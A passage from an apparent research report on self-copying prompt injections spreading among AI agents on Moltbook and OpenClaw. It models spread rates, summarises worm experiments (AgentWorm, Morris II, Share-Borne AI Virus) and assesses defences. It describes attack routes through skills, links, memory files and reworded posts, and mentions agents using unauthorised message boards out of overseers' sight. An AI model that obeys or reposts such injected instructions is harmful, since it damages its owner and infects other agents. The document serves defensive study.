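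Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, give a more hopeful account. They examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments and classed 18.4% of the posts as "action-inducing". Those posts drew a larger share of replies that cautioned against something, and slightly fewer endorsements, than other posts. Insults were rare under both kinds of post. Manik and Wang interpret this as agents regulating one another without human moderators.

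Their method makes that conclusion uncertain. The researchers counted a post as action-inducing if it contained any word from a list that included "use", "run" and "should", so harmless advice about a calendar would qualify. The 18.4% therefore doesn't measure how many posts were dangerous. They identified cautionary replies by words such as "unsafe" and "risky", which agents might also use when agreeing with a post about security. They call the difference significant but describe no statistical test, and they did not know whether any agent followed the instructions.

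Both studies at least suggest that some agents noticed danger and commented on it. The platform had no way to use those comments to lower a post's rank.

### Whether ranking caused the spread

Some manipulative posts on Moltbook received high scores, but the public record doesn't show that ranking exposed more agents to them or that more agents acted on them as a result. To establish that, researchers would need to know each post's position in the feed over time and which agents fetched it. Moltbook may have such records, but the public archives contain only posts, comments and vote totals.

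False votes still probably brought some real readers. If the hot feed sorted mainly by votes, as its stuck posts suggest, a post with 700,000 points would have appeared near the top for every agent that requested the feed. The ranking would then have helped spread the post, even if no honest agent had voted for it.

The comment counts give this only weak support. The four top posts had a total of 6,576 comments, far more than most posts get. But "The Scoreboard is Fake" had more comments than all four combined, though its score was only 522, and the posts that Zenity later found stuck at the top had at least 43,000 comments each. Spam bots wrote so many of the comments that the counts are only a rough guide to readership, so they can't settle the question.

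Malicious text could also reach agents without a high score of its own. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 19.9% of malicious comments were under posts that their method also classed as malicious. Most of the others were under posts with a milder label, where any agent that opened the thread could read them. An attacker who comments on a popular post benefits from its position without any votes, and comparing only the scores of posts won't reveal this.

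The apparent correction of scores offers a better test of ranking's effect than any of the published averages. If "TOTAL PURGE" went from 65,306 points to 190, it should have lost its place in a feed sorted by votes, while its text stayed the same. Researchers could check whether new comments then fell faster than they normally do as a post ages, and compare the decline with that of posts whose scores didn't change. A sharp drop would be good evidence that readers had been finding the post through its ranking.

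Even that would not show whether agents obeyed the malicious posts. *When Agents Talk* did not try to measure whether the posts compromised any agent, and the archives record only what happened on Moltbook. If an agent read a post and ran a command on its owner's computer, the archives would show this only if the agent also wrote about it on the site.

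## How an instruction copies itself from agent to agent

An injected instruction that one agent obeys does its damage once, on one owner's computer. If the agents that obey it also pass it on, it becomes what computer security calls a worm, something that spreads copies of itself. It spreads only if an agent reads the text, obeys it and writes it out again, and another agent reads the new copy.

The request to copy can be ordinary. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, describes an example that OpenAI found while attacking its own models in simulation. An email contained a hidden request for the assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The assistant did both, so its reply carried the same request to the next reader.

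### Three worms from 2024

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, one of the best-known early examples of a self-copying instruction, and named it after a 1988 internet worm. It spread among email assistants that automatically filed incoming mail and consulted those files when drafting replies. An assistant would retrieve the hostile message and copy it into outgoing mail.

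In *Agent Smith*, an image placed in one simulated agent's memory spread as agents talked in pairs, according to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026). *Agent Smith*'s full title gives the potential reach as one million agents. *Prompt Infection*, by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, showed that plain text could also copy itself between models that exchange messages directly.

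The software around the model made these attacks much easier. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, point out that when a system stores incoming text and images unchanged, it copies the instruction without the agent having to be persuaded of anything. Moltbook doesn't copy posts this way, so an agent there has to choose to write the text out again. This makes it harder for an instruction to spread, although agents on Moltbook write posts routinely.

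### The reproduction number of a post

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of further agents that one affected agent causes to be affected. If each affected agent publishes one copy, then for a feed

*R* = readers per copy × share of readers who obey and repost

Suppose 1,000 agents each check the feed every 30 minutes, at scattered times, and 0.4% of those that read a certain post obey it and repost it.

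| Time each copy stays visible | Readers per copy | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 200 | 0.8 |
| 7.5 minutes | 250 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 500 | 2 |
| 30 minutes or more | 1,000 | 4 |

At six minutes, each post leads to 0.8 new posts on average. Because this is fewer than one, the chain dies out, with an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five posts including the original. At 30 minutes, one post leads to four, then 16, then 64, until there are no new agents left to affect.

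An information cascade can help an injected instruction spread by keeping the post that carries it visible for longer. If early votes keep the post near the top for half an hour instead of six minutes, *R*, the average number of new copies each copy produces, rises from 0.8 to 4, even though agents are no more likely to obey the instruction. The votes can come from agents that don't obey the instruction or even notice it.

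For the instruction to keep spreading, its copies need that visibility too. Suppose votes lift only the original, and every copy disappears after six minutes. The original produces four copies, and each starts a chain with an *R* of 0.8, so the expected total is 1 + 4 × 5, or 21 posts. That is about four times as many as without the votes, but the spread still ends. One way to get the copies upvoted is to include in the instruction a request that every reader upvote the post, as one early campaign on Moltbook did.

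At an *R* of 4, how far the instruction spreads also depends on whether the same agents obey it each time. If the 0.4% are always the same four agents, perhaps because they run an unusually weak model, the spread stops after those four have reposted. If instead every agent has a separate 0.4% chance of obeying each time it reads a copy, nearly all of them eventually obey. The standard formula for an epidemic in which each agent reposts at most once gives a total of about 980. The tests of repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 fell between these extremes.

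Papadopoulos and colleagues also express the threshold as a number of contacts. If a contact passes the instruction on with probability *p*, spread tends to grow when each affected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. If *p* is 0.4%, that threshold is 250 agents. Wang and Saxena (2026) give a far lower threshold in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a study of AI agents in finance. They say that at published injection rates, a channel read by ten agents is enough for an outbreak, even with the most resistant model in one benchmark.

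Their estimate implies a *p* of more than 10%. In the public hijacking competition, success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, which would require 200 readers at the lowest rate and 12 at the highest. Rates like these usually measure whether an agent carries out one harmful act, not whether it also reposts the text, so the true thresholds could be higher. But agents may be more likely to copy a harmless-looking message than to send out a password.

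### AgentWorm in the laboratory

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on OpenClaw, which used several copies of the March 2026 version on one isolated machine. The agents had separate files and could communicate only through a simulated group chat, so the experiment had no feed, ranking or votes.

The worm could reach a new agent through a link to a web page, a recommended skill (an add-on package of instructions for agents), or a direct message containing the full text. The researchers combined each of these three paths with three kinds of harmful command and ran 50 trials of each combination on each of five models, 2,250 in all. A trial succeeded only if the target saved the instruction in its own configuration file, carried out the command after a restart, and then passed the instruction on.

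| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All paths | All paths, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |
| Average | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 46% |

These rates are much higher than those in the hijacking competition, partly because an affected agent could talk to its target for up to eight turns and try again twice. This persistence nearly doubled the success rate with Kimi-K2.5. The models also differ. None came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, though four of the five were among the most used with OpenClaw at the time.

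The skill path worked best with four of the five models. However, the researchers list skill packages installed in advance among the scripted parts of the experiment, so the 82% may not account for how hard it is to get an agent to install a stranger's package.

Requiring all three steps slightly understates how contagious the worm was. Kimi-K2.5 carried out the command in 48% of trials but passed the instruction on in 55%, so some agents refused the harmful act but still spread the text. The researchers call these agents asymptomatic carriers, and an owner who checked only for damage would miss them.

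In a separate test, the researchers followed 90 chains for up to five hops, where a hop is one successful transfer to a new agent. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when they used skills, 4.1 when they used web pages, and 3.0 when they used direct messages. A skill or a link points every new agent to the same unchanged text, but a direct message passes through a model that may reword it. Over several hops, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer. Since the test stopped at five hops, the longest chains might have gone further.

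### Why AgentWorm has two reproduction numbers

The researchers used these success rates to project what would happen among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They report two ranges for *R*, 2.0 to 4.2 and 21 to 32, which come from the same data but measure different things.

The lower range counts new cases per affected agent in one cycle of interaction. The researchers assumed that each agent has five contacts per cycle, so the count is 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5.

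The higher range takes account of how long an agent stays affected. The model assumes that owners clean 5% of affected agents in each cycle, after which those agents can catch the instruction again. An agent therefore stays affected for about 20 cycles on average. To combine growth and recovery, the researchers converted both to continuous rates and divided one by the other:

*R* = ln(1 + new cases per cycle)/[−ln(1 − share cleaned per cycle)]

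For Kimi-K2.5 this is ln(3)/0.0513, or about 21, and for MiniMax-M2.5 it is ln(5.2)/0.0513, or about 32. The higher range is closer to the usual meaning of *R*, because it covers the whole time an agent is affected.

The difference matters because 1 is the threshold for growth only for the higher figure. If 5% of affected agents recover each cycle, the number affected grows whenever each one causes more than about 0.053 new cases per cycle. With five contacts per cycle, a success rate just above 1% would be enough. In the projection, the share of agents affected at any time levels off at 95–97% for all five models. Even when owners clean half of the affected agents every cycle, 37–58% of all agents remain affected.

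### How well the assumptions hold

The 5% recovery rate per cycle is a guess, and the paper doesn't specify how long a cycle is. If a cycle is one 30-minute heartbeat, an agent stays affected for about ten hours on average, which seems too short for owners who rarely look at their agents. If a cycle is a day, the average is about 20 days, which seems long once news of a worm gets out. In the model, a cleaned agent can also catch the same instruction again immediately, though an owner who had just found a worm might well change the agent's settings.

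Still, the projected growth doesn't depend much on this guess. With five contacts, owners would have to clean more than 67% of affected agents per cycle to stop the spread with Kimi-K2.5, and more than 81% with MiniMax-M2.5.

The researchers also assumed five contacts per cycle, a figure they call conservative but didn't measure. If each affected agent makes one contact per cycle and half of them are cleaned each cycle, their model predicts that the worm dies out. If only 5% recover each cycle, even Kimi-K2.5's first-attempt rate of 22% would sustain the worm, provided each affected agent met a new target about once every four cycles.

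The worm's spread therefore depends heavily on the supply of new targets. The model assumes random mixing, in which an affected agent keeps meeting agents drawn from the whole population. In a closed group chat of six, however, one agent can affect at most five others, no matter how many cycles pass, and the worm can spread further only through a member who also belongs to another group. Real networks may have many such members, but the projection doesn't model how groups overlap.

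AgentWorm's contact pattern is doubtful for group chats, whereas its success rates are doubtful for a feed such as Moltbook's. Moltbook shows the same posts to agents all over the world, which is fairly close to random mixing, and one post may have hundreds of readers instead of five. But most of those readers see a post only once, and few pairs of agents interact in both directions, so an eight-turn conversation with two further attempts would be unusual.

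The researchers acknowledge that an instruction would probably spread more slowly in practice. Other messages would compete for an agent's attention, people might notice strange requests, and not every owner keeps the default settings.

### What other simulations found

A later paper, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), measured *R* from traced transmissions instead of projecting it. It studied personal assistants that never talk to one another but whose owners exchange files. An assistant reads a hostile file, stores the instruction in its memory and later writes it into a new file, which someone else's assistant reads. In the version tested most, assistants also sent their files through the attacker's server, which restored the instruction's original text.

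In simulations with 30 assistants and three hostile files at the start, each assistant affected early on passed the instruction to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, *R*, then fell below 1 as fewer unaffected assistants remained. The instruction eventually reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running DeepSeek V4 Pro or GPT-OSS-120B.

Transmission varied widely around the average. Of the affected assistants, 53% affected no others, while the most contagious 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Each of the three biggest spreaders was the assistant whose files had the most readers in its run. On a forum, an account with many followers could have the same effect. With transmission this uneven, many introductions of a worm would fail quickly, and a few would cause most of the harm.

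Lack of exposure limited the spread more than resistance did. Assistants that read an affected file adopted the attacker's goal in 69–100% of cases, depending on the model, but only 18–55% of the files that unaffected assistants read carried that goal. This fits the formula for a feed, in which an instruction spreads little if few agents read it, even when most of those that read it obey.

Newer models made the attack more expensive. The researchers used an AI system to refine the hostile text, and it took 4,002 test jobs to find a version that spread among assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when the text had about a 20% chance of reaching a second assistant. They expect that a larger budget would succeed. The Luna result makes this plausible, but it hasn't been tested.

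The content of a message can also change as it spreads. Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideas along chains of agents that met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history. Some ideas survived ten hops, while others kept spreading at the same rate but gradually lost their original meaning. For example, a message about American dominance became one about the importance of the agents' own computer system. This drift weakens an attacker's control but doesn't necessarily stop the copying. Some of the evolved messages included instructions for each agent to prevent drift by reproducing parts of the text exactly.

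Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones in these experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all resisted a message promoting AI supremacy that spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash. Agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested whether differences in agent software would block the spread. In their lab tests, an instruction travelled three hops within each of three unnamed agent frameworks, and also across them, with no human action after the first message. Its speed depended mainly on the heartbeat interval. They tested only GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old by late 2026, and most of their results are qualitative. This is good evidence that mixing agent software does not by itself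 stop an instruction from spreading, but weak evidence of how often current models would comply.

A heartbeat of 30 minutes would leave people little time to react. In the illustrative example with an *R* of 4, four rounds of copying would take at most two hours and produce about 340 posts, if there were still enough new agents to copy the instruction.

An epidemic among agents could also begin without an attacker. Wu and colleagues propose that an agent may occasionally adopt an unsafe strategy by accident, which they call mutation. Other agents may then copy the strategy, and some may recover by correcting themselves. In their model, *R* is the number of times an affected agent hands its work to others before it recovers, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the strategy.

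They tested only the adoption step, using 20 scenarios. Agents given a normal task did harm in 0–5% of cases. When agents had to continue work in which an earlier agent was about to take a forbidden action, they did harm in 40–95% of cases, depending on the model. The gap suggests that an agent's good record when working alone doesn't reliably predict what it will do after exposure to another agent's unsafe work. But the researchers placed the unsafe work directly in the agent's own history, where it probably influences the agent more than a stranger's post would. They say their results don't demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade.

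### How an instruction outlasts its post

A Moltbook post may be visible for only a few minutes, but an agent can save what it has read. Once an injected instruction is in one of the agent's memory or configuration files, the model reads it in later sessions as part of its own notes. Deleting the original post does not remove the agent's copy.

AgentWorm tested how long such changes last by restarting affected agents five times in each of 90 trials. The instruction was still in the configuration file after every restart. Depending on the path, agents carried out the saved command after 78–90% of restarts.

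Saved instructions also raise *R*, because an agent can repost at more than one check-in. In the illustrative example, a copy visible for six minutes produces 0.8 new cases. An agent that remembers the instruction and reposts it at five check-ins produces up to 4, if most of the readers are new each time. Memory can therefore increase the spread, as votes do, and hiding a post from the feed won't fully stop it because agents that saved the instruction can still repost it.

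Agents don't save everything they are told to. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was often reluctant to overwrite the file describing its character. The messages that spread best among those agents were requests to create additional files instead.

Shared files can bring an instruction back after an owner has cleaned an agent's memory. In one run described in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps. It directly affected 14 assistants, and the chains that began with it accounted for 22 of the 30 cases in that run. A quiet period is weak evidence that an outbreak has ended, because in other runs the spread stopped for more than 20 steps and then resumed when somebody opened an old file.

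Instructions can also spread through skills. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, and an affected agent only has to recommend it by name. Each new agent receives the instructions in full, as the long chains in the AgentWorm experiment show. An agent that installs the skill keeps its copy even after the recommendation has vanished from the feed. The drawback for the attacker is the reliance on a single registry. If the package disappears from it, new installations stop, but existing ones remain.

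Skill files don't guarantee that an instruction will spread, though. *Share-Borne AI Virus* mentions 2026 work by another group, Wu and others, on poisoned skills for coding agents. They also tested a cycle that ran through social media posts, and it never reached a second hop. Because that test is closer to Moltbook than a group chat is, its result is a reason not to apply the high laboratory rates directly to a feed.

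### Whether an outbreak has happened in public

The closest thing to an instruction copying itself in the field comes from a campaign in which Zenity Labs got agents on Moltbook to visit a link. Zenity noticed other agents republishing variations of its posts and links to three examples. It doesn't give a total or establish whether the variations still contained the link, or whether any agent copied another agent's variation.

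Those reposts are weak evidence of a worm. Zenity says it asked agents to follow a link, not to repost the text, so the agents may have imitated a topic that seemed popular. An owner could also have told an agent to write about it. To show self-sustaining spread, researchers would have to trace an instruction through several generations of accounts with different owners and find that each copy led to more than one new copy on average.

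Repeated text alone can't show that an instruction has copied itself from agent to agent, because Moltbook is full of exact copies. However, Moltbook suspended Zenity's account for 24 hours for reusing a post, so an instruction that relied on exact copies might not spread far. Rewording the instruction could avoid such a check, but its meaning could change as agents reword it.

No self-sustaining outbreak of an injected instruction on a public agent platform appears to have been documented as of mid-October 2026. OpenAI disclosed its own examples of self-replicating prompt injections on 25 September. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that the company saw no impact outside simulated tool use. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI also had no sign that such injections had been part of a real security incident. Other reports describe OpenAI agents sharing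 information through unauthorised message boards in 2026, but Wu and colleagues caution that these reports don't establish how the agents' strategies spread.

The lack of a documented case is only moderately reassuring. Moltbook's public archives would show an instruction that agents reposted openly, but not one that spread through private messages, memory files or skills. A worm that made agents do nothing conspicuous could also be mistaken for the repetition that is normal on the site. A large outbreak that emptied wallets would be much harder to miss, because the owners would notice the losses.

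## Platform designs that limit spread

An injected instruction keeps spreading only while its reproduction number, *R*, stays above 1. *R* depends on how many agents read a copy, what share of them obey it, what share of those repost it, and how long an affected agent keeps reposting before it recovers. Platforms can act on *R* directly by limiting or removing posts, developers by restricting what their agent software does, and owners by changing their own agents' settings. Changing how votes rank posts or checking who owns each account affects *R* only indirectly.

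Most tests of these measures took place in laboratories. The best evidence from a live site comes from Moltbook's changes to its own instructions.

### What happened when Moltbook changed its instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the text files with instructions for agents on how to use Moltbook, dating from 30 January to 5 March 2026. They found six changes to the instructions and compared activity on the site before and after each one, usually over a week.

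| Date in 2026 | Change | Activity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | First-day limits for new agents: 3 posts, 20 comments, one new community | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
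| 14 February | Rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post appears; looser rules on following accounts | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day; spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% of posts |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice against posting "just because it's been a while" | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

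Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits changed agents' behaviour immediately, but that agents ignored advice until it became a checklist step. Upvoting, for example, was only a recommendation until about 1 March.

The figures only partly support that conclusion. The hard limit on comments had no visible effect, while posting fell in March after a sentence of advice. The new upvoting step also had little effect on how often agents upvoted.

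The 88% fall in new agents' activity is also hard to attribute to the February limits. New agents averaged 3.78 posts on their first day before the change and 3.57 after it. Since the limit was three posts, Moltbook can't have enforced it strictly. New agents' other actions, presumably mostly comments, fell from about 29 to 0.4. A limit of 20 comments could produce such a low average only if a few newcomers had written nearly all the comments before. Comments also fell across the whole site, from a peak of 2.2 million a day around 5 February to under 10,000 a day a week later, so something else probably caused much of the fall.

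The cryptocurrency rule has a similar problem, because other posts in the general community fell almost as fast as cryptocurrency posts, whose share dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. If the share had stayed the same, there would have been about 4,700 cryptocurrency posts a day instead of 4,167, so the rule explains only about 600 of the nearly 20,000 that disappeared. The share later fell to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, so the rule may have worked slowly, but the share then jumped to 53.1%.

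Every agent received each change at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Moltbook could get much better evidence by sending a new version of the file to a random half of its agents. All six changes also came before Meta announced its purchase of the site on 10 March, so they aren't evidence of how Meta runs it.

Even so, edits to these files can probably change how much agents post. The clearest case is the move to half-hourly check-ins, under which agents were instructed to visit eight times as often, with no action needed from their owners.

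### Why the instruction file is a risky safeguard

In an outbreak, Moltbook could use the file to tell nearly every agent not to repost a certain text. But the file could also spread harmful instructions, and agents that obey its urgent safety notices would be easy to deceive with a false one.

Reid and colleagues recommend that publishers of agent tools digitally sign each release, so that agents can check where it came from before using it. If Moltbook signed its instruction file, agents could detect changes made by someone who broke into the website but didn't have the signing key. A signature wouldn't protect agents from a dishonest employee or a mistake by Moltbook.

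Owners can instead read the file, save a copy, and have the agent use only that copy. The agent is then safe from later changes, but it also misses any emergency warning.

Agent software could automatically accept changes to the file only if they restrict the agent, such as a lower posting limit or a longer time between visits, and require the owner's approval for any others. Someone who took over the file could still silence agents but couldn't give them new tasks without that approval. No published study appears to have tested this.

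### Reducing the number of readers

#### Posting limits

A posting limit stops one affected agent from publishing many copies. It would have helped on 31 January, when two accounts published more than a thousand posts in a minute. The limit is weaker against an operator with many accounts. For example, Zenity Labs used several to get around Moltbook's limits.

When agents read from a list of the newest posts, a posting limit also gives each remaining post more readers, including any malicious posts. Suppose agents fetch the 15 newest posts at every check-in and write *k* posts per check-in on average. They read 15 posts for every *k* they write, so the average post gets 15/*k* readers. If agents write one post in every ten check-ins, each post gets 150 readers. If a limit halves their posting, each remaining post gets 300. When posting on Moltbook fell by almost half in March, the time a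 new post spent among the 15 newest rose from about 38 seconds to 74. A limit therefore works best if it restricts only heavy posters.

The time between check-ins doesn't appear in this formula. If every agent visits less often, agents read less, but they also write less, so each post stays on the list longer. Returning from half-hourly to four-hourly visits would therefore leave *R* about the same. But each round of copying would take eight times as long, giving people more time to find and remove the posts.

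#### Duplicate detection

After Moltbook suspended its account for reusing a post, Zenity varied the wording. Rewording is more of a problem for a self-copying instruction, whose meaning can drift from agent to agent, as Papadopoulos and colleagues found. An attacker facing a duplicate filter must therefore choose between exact copies, which the filter can catch, and reworded ones, which may lose the original instruction.

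An attacker can avoid this choice by keeping the instruction on an outside page and varying only the posts that link to it. A platform would have to look for repeated links as well as repeated text, and check comments as well as posts, since 80.2% of the links Zerhoudi and colleagues found were in comments. These checks would also flag some legitimate messages. About a third of early messages on Moltbook were exact copies of others, many of them harmless, and honest agents also share popular links.

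#### Scanning posts before delivery

A platform can scan each post and hold back any that look like injected instructions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports encouraging results from a similar check on text that an assistant is about to save to memory. It used an off-the-shelf classifier to check whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. The classifier flagged every memory entry that carried the paper's main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless entries that resembled instructions. With so few examples, the true false-alarm rate for such entries could be from about 5% to 37%.

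False alarms matter because most posts are harmless. Suppose 200 of 10,000 daily posts are malicious and a scanner catches 180 of them. If it flags 1% of the harmless posts, it holds back 98 harmless posts. If it flags 17%, the rate in the small test, it holds back more than 1,600, and about nine in ten flagged posts are harmless. The real rate would probably be well below 17%, because the test used harmless entries that were unusually hard to distinguish from attacks.

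A scanner that catches 90% of malicious texts doesn't necessarily reduce *R* by 90%. It usually treats identical copies the same way, so it stops nearly all copies of some instructions and almost none of others. An attacker can keep rewriting a text until it gets through, and every copy of that version will then get through too.

Attackers who adapt in this way have defeated many defences that did well in their original tests. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, discussed a paper on this problem, *The Attacker Moves Second*. Tests of the models themselves have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had reached the ceiling on common robustness tests, while its earlier models were highly vulnerable to a new automated attacker. A high score on an old test is therefore weak evidence that a system will resist an attack written for it.

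A platform can limit spread without scanning every post equally closely. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a fifth of affected assistants caused 69% of transmissions. Stopping those transmissions would have cut *R* from 2.1 to about 0.65. Nobody could have identified exactly those assistants in advance, but the most widely read files would have been a good place to start. Moltbook could likewise scan a post again, more thoroughly, before it enters the hot feed.

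### Reducing the share of readers that obey

#### Warnings

Papadopoulos and colleagues edited the file describing an agent's character to include a paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas. Agents with this warning became almost completely immune, even when the researchers evolved new messages to get past it. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded an affected agent to remove the message from its file.

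If a warning gave complete immunity, only a share of 1 − 1/*R* of the agents would need it, provided the immune agents were spread evenly among the readers. For an *R* of 4, that is 75%.

Warnings were much less effective in the AgentWorm experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of security instructions, drawn from guides and templates that OpenClaw users had published, on four models. General advice to be careful lowered the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. The rate was 53% with an added instruction to treat outside content as data, and 37% with a ban on outsiders changing the agent's configuration.

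The warnings often failed because the worm had already written its instruction into the same file as the warning. Models gave both the same authority and tended to follow whichever contained more concrete, numbered steps.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Papadopoulos and colleagues' warning described self-spreading messages directly, while the OpenClaw warnings covered prompt injection more generally. AgentWorm's instruction looked like routine setup, and the affected agent could try three times to persuade its target. The studies also used mostly different models. Testing both warnings against both kinds of attack would show which differences matter most. Until then, it is safer to assume that a warning reduces obedience by roughly the 43% reported in AgentWorm than to assume that it eliminates obedience.

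Telling agents that they are on a social network also helps. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that this made agents trust messages less and greatly reduced the spread. They then built a local copy of Moltbook, where their method failed to produce any text that spread by itself. Agents distrusted the posts, and unrelated posts diluted the message. The researchers had to add a conventional computer virus to get moderate spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash. An install script overwrote the character file of any agent that ran it, so the agent no longer needed to be persuaded.

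This is good reason to think *R* for a purely written instruction may already be below 1 on a busy forum. It also suggests that stopping agents from running strangers' scripts could help more than a better post filter. But the researchers tried a limited range of attacks, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such text exists.

#### Labels for the source of a text

Labels can show an agent which text came from its owner and which from a stranger. But models often respond to a text's style and ignore the label. A label can also disappear when an agent copies a stranger's words into its own notes.

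Zha and Wang propose that once a model has read untrusted text, the software should mark everything the model writes as untrusted until a separate check clears it. This prevents an instruction from gaining authority when an agent saves it, but it will also mark many harmless notes as untrusted.

Signatures can prove who sent a message. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combined them with filters on incoming text, limits on each agent's permissions and a monitor for unusual behaviour. In a test with 14 types of attack, the combination reduced the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. A workflow with six agents took 4.7% longer to run, not counting the effect of legitimate messages blocked by mistake.

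The signatures would probably help less on Moltbook than in a company's own system. They could show which account posted a message, but posts from strangers are normal on a forum, and an affected agent would also sign the copies it posted.

*Multi-Agent Security Tax*, an earlier study that Wu and colleagues cite, found that defences against the spread of malicious instructions can also make agents worse at working together. On Moltbook, an agent so suspicious that it distrusts every comment will also ignore other agents' warnings about an attack.

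### Reducing the share that repost

#### Permissions

Zha and Wang tested a worm on one agent framework with different permissions turned off. Without permission to send messages, an affected agent saved the instruction but couldn't pass it on. Without permission to write files, it passed the instruction on but couldn't save it. Turning off both stopped the worm, but also much of the agent's legitimate work.

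In the AgentWorm tests, restricting which commands an agent could run protected its owner but did little to stop the injected instruction from spreading. The share of agents that carried out the harmful command fell from 71% to zero, but 70% still passed the instruction on, compared with 76% before the restriction.

A platform design that limits spread is still worth having, because some agents will be fooled whatever the other defences. OpenAI makes this argument by comparing an agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. The employer should expect some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits what the worker can do.

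Meta's security researchers turned a similar idea into the "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison discussed in the same 2025 entry. The rule is that an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that reads and posts on Moltbook already has two, so it should have no access to its owner's private data. The rule would prevent many data thefts, but an agent that followed it could still repost an injected instruction.

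#### Separating reading from posting

To reduce *R*, the separation has to come between reading and posting. After an agent reads untrusted text, Zha and Wang's full defence blocks risky actions, including messages to other agents and changes to files that the agent will load later. Zha and Wang prove that a worm can't complete its cycle under these rules if the software intercepts every relevant action and never loses a label. The defence blocked every attack they tried on one framework. They have not yet published how much it slows agents down.

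Applied strictly, this rule would stop a Moltbook agent from commenting on a post it had just read. The site would have to either exempt replies, which would let injected instructions spread again, or have a person approve them.

#### Approval

Owners could stop most copying by carefully reading every post before their agents send it, but few would do this every half hour. Zhang and colleagues found a complaint from an OpenClaw user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then switched to a looser setting. In another report, choosing "Always Allow" for one harmless command gave the agent permission to use the whole command line.

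A second model could check whether an agent's plan matches what the user wants, as one from Google does, according to Gizmodo. Google's model isn't given third-party content, so a hostile post can't influence it directly. This should work well if the user has asked for a flight and the agent is about to send an unrelated email. It would probably work less well on Moltbook, where the owner may have asked the agent only to take part, and reposting something would fit that request.

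Approval is more practical when it covers only rare actions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* recommends asking the user before an agent uploads anything to a new destination, or allowing the agent to contact only approved sites. OpenClaw's standard web tool, by contrast, can reach any public site. The same approach could apply to installing skills, AgentWorm's most effective route.

### Speeding up recovery

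#### Sandboxes

The most successful measure in the AgentWorm tests was OpenClaw's optional sandbox, an isolated area where the agent's tools run. With the sandbox on, the worm failed in every trial. When a session ends, the software discards any changes the agent has made to its files in the sandbox, including a saved instruction.

This result may not fully apply to Moltbook. AgentWorm counted as successful only if it survived a restart, but a Moltbook agent could read an instruction and repost it during one visit without saving anything. A sandbox would limit that agent to one round of reposting, unless the agent read the instruction again later.

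A sandbox also needs the right network settings. Wu and colleagues started two containers, the isolated environments many sandboxes use, with the default settings of a common tool for testing coding agents. One container could still send data to the other over a shared network. Turning off the receiving container's network access stopped this. But an agent needs network access to use Moltbook, so this fix suits only tools that can work without it.

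The agent also loses useful changes to its own files, which is a drawback for its owner. Making only the most important files read-only would be less disruptive. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with the message in their character file, which the model loads at every start, passed it on in 55% of encounters. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17%, and in most of the other encounters they never tried to.

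Few owners seem to use these protections. Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub in April 2026 for public OpenClaw configuration files and found 82 they could read. None had the sandbox turned on, and only three restricted commands. Many were templates or old backups, and owners who publish their settings may not be typical, so these counts are only a rough guide. Of the 36 backups, 29 controlled who could connect to the agent, but that doesn't help when the agent itself fetches a hostile post.

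#### Removing posts and cleaning agents

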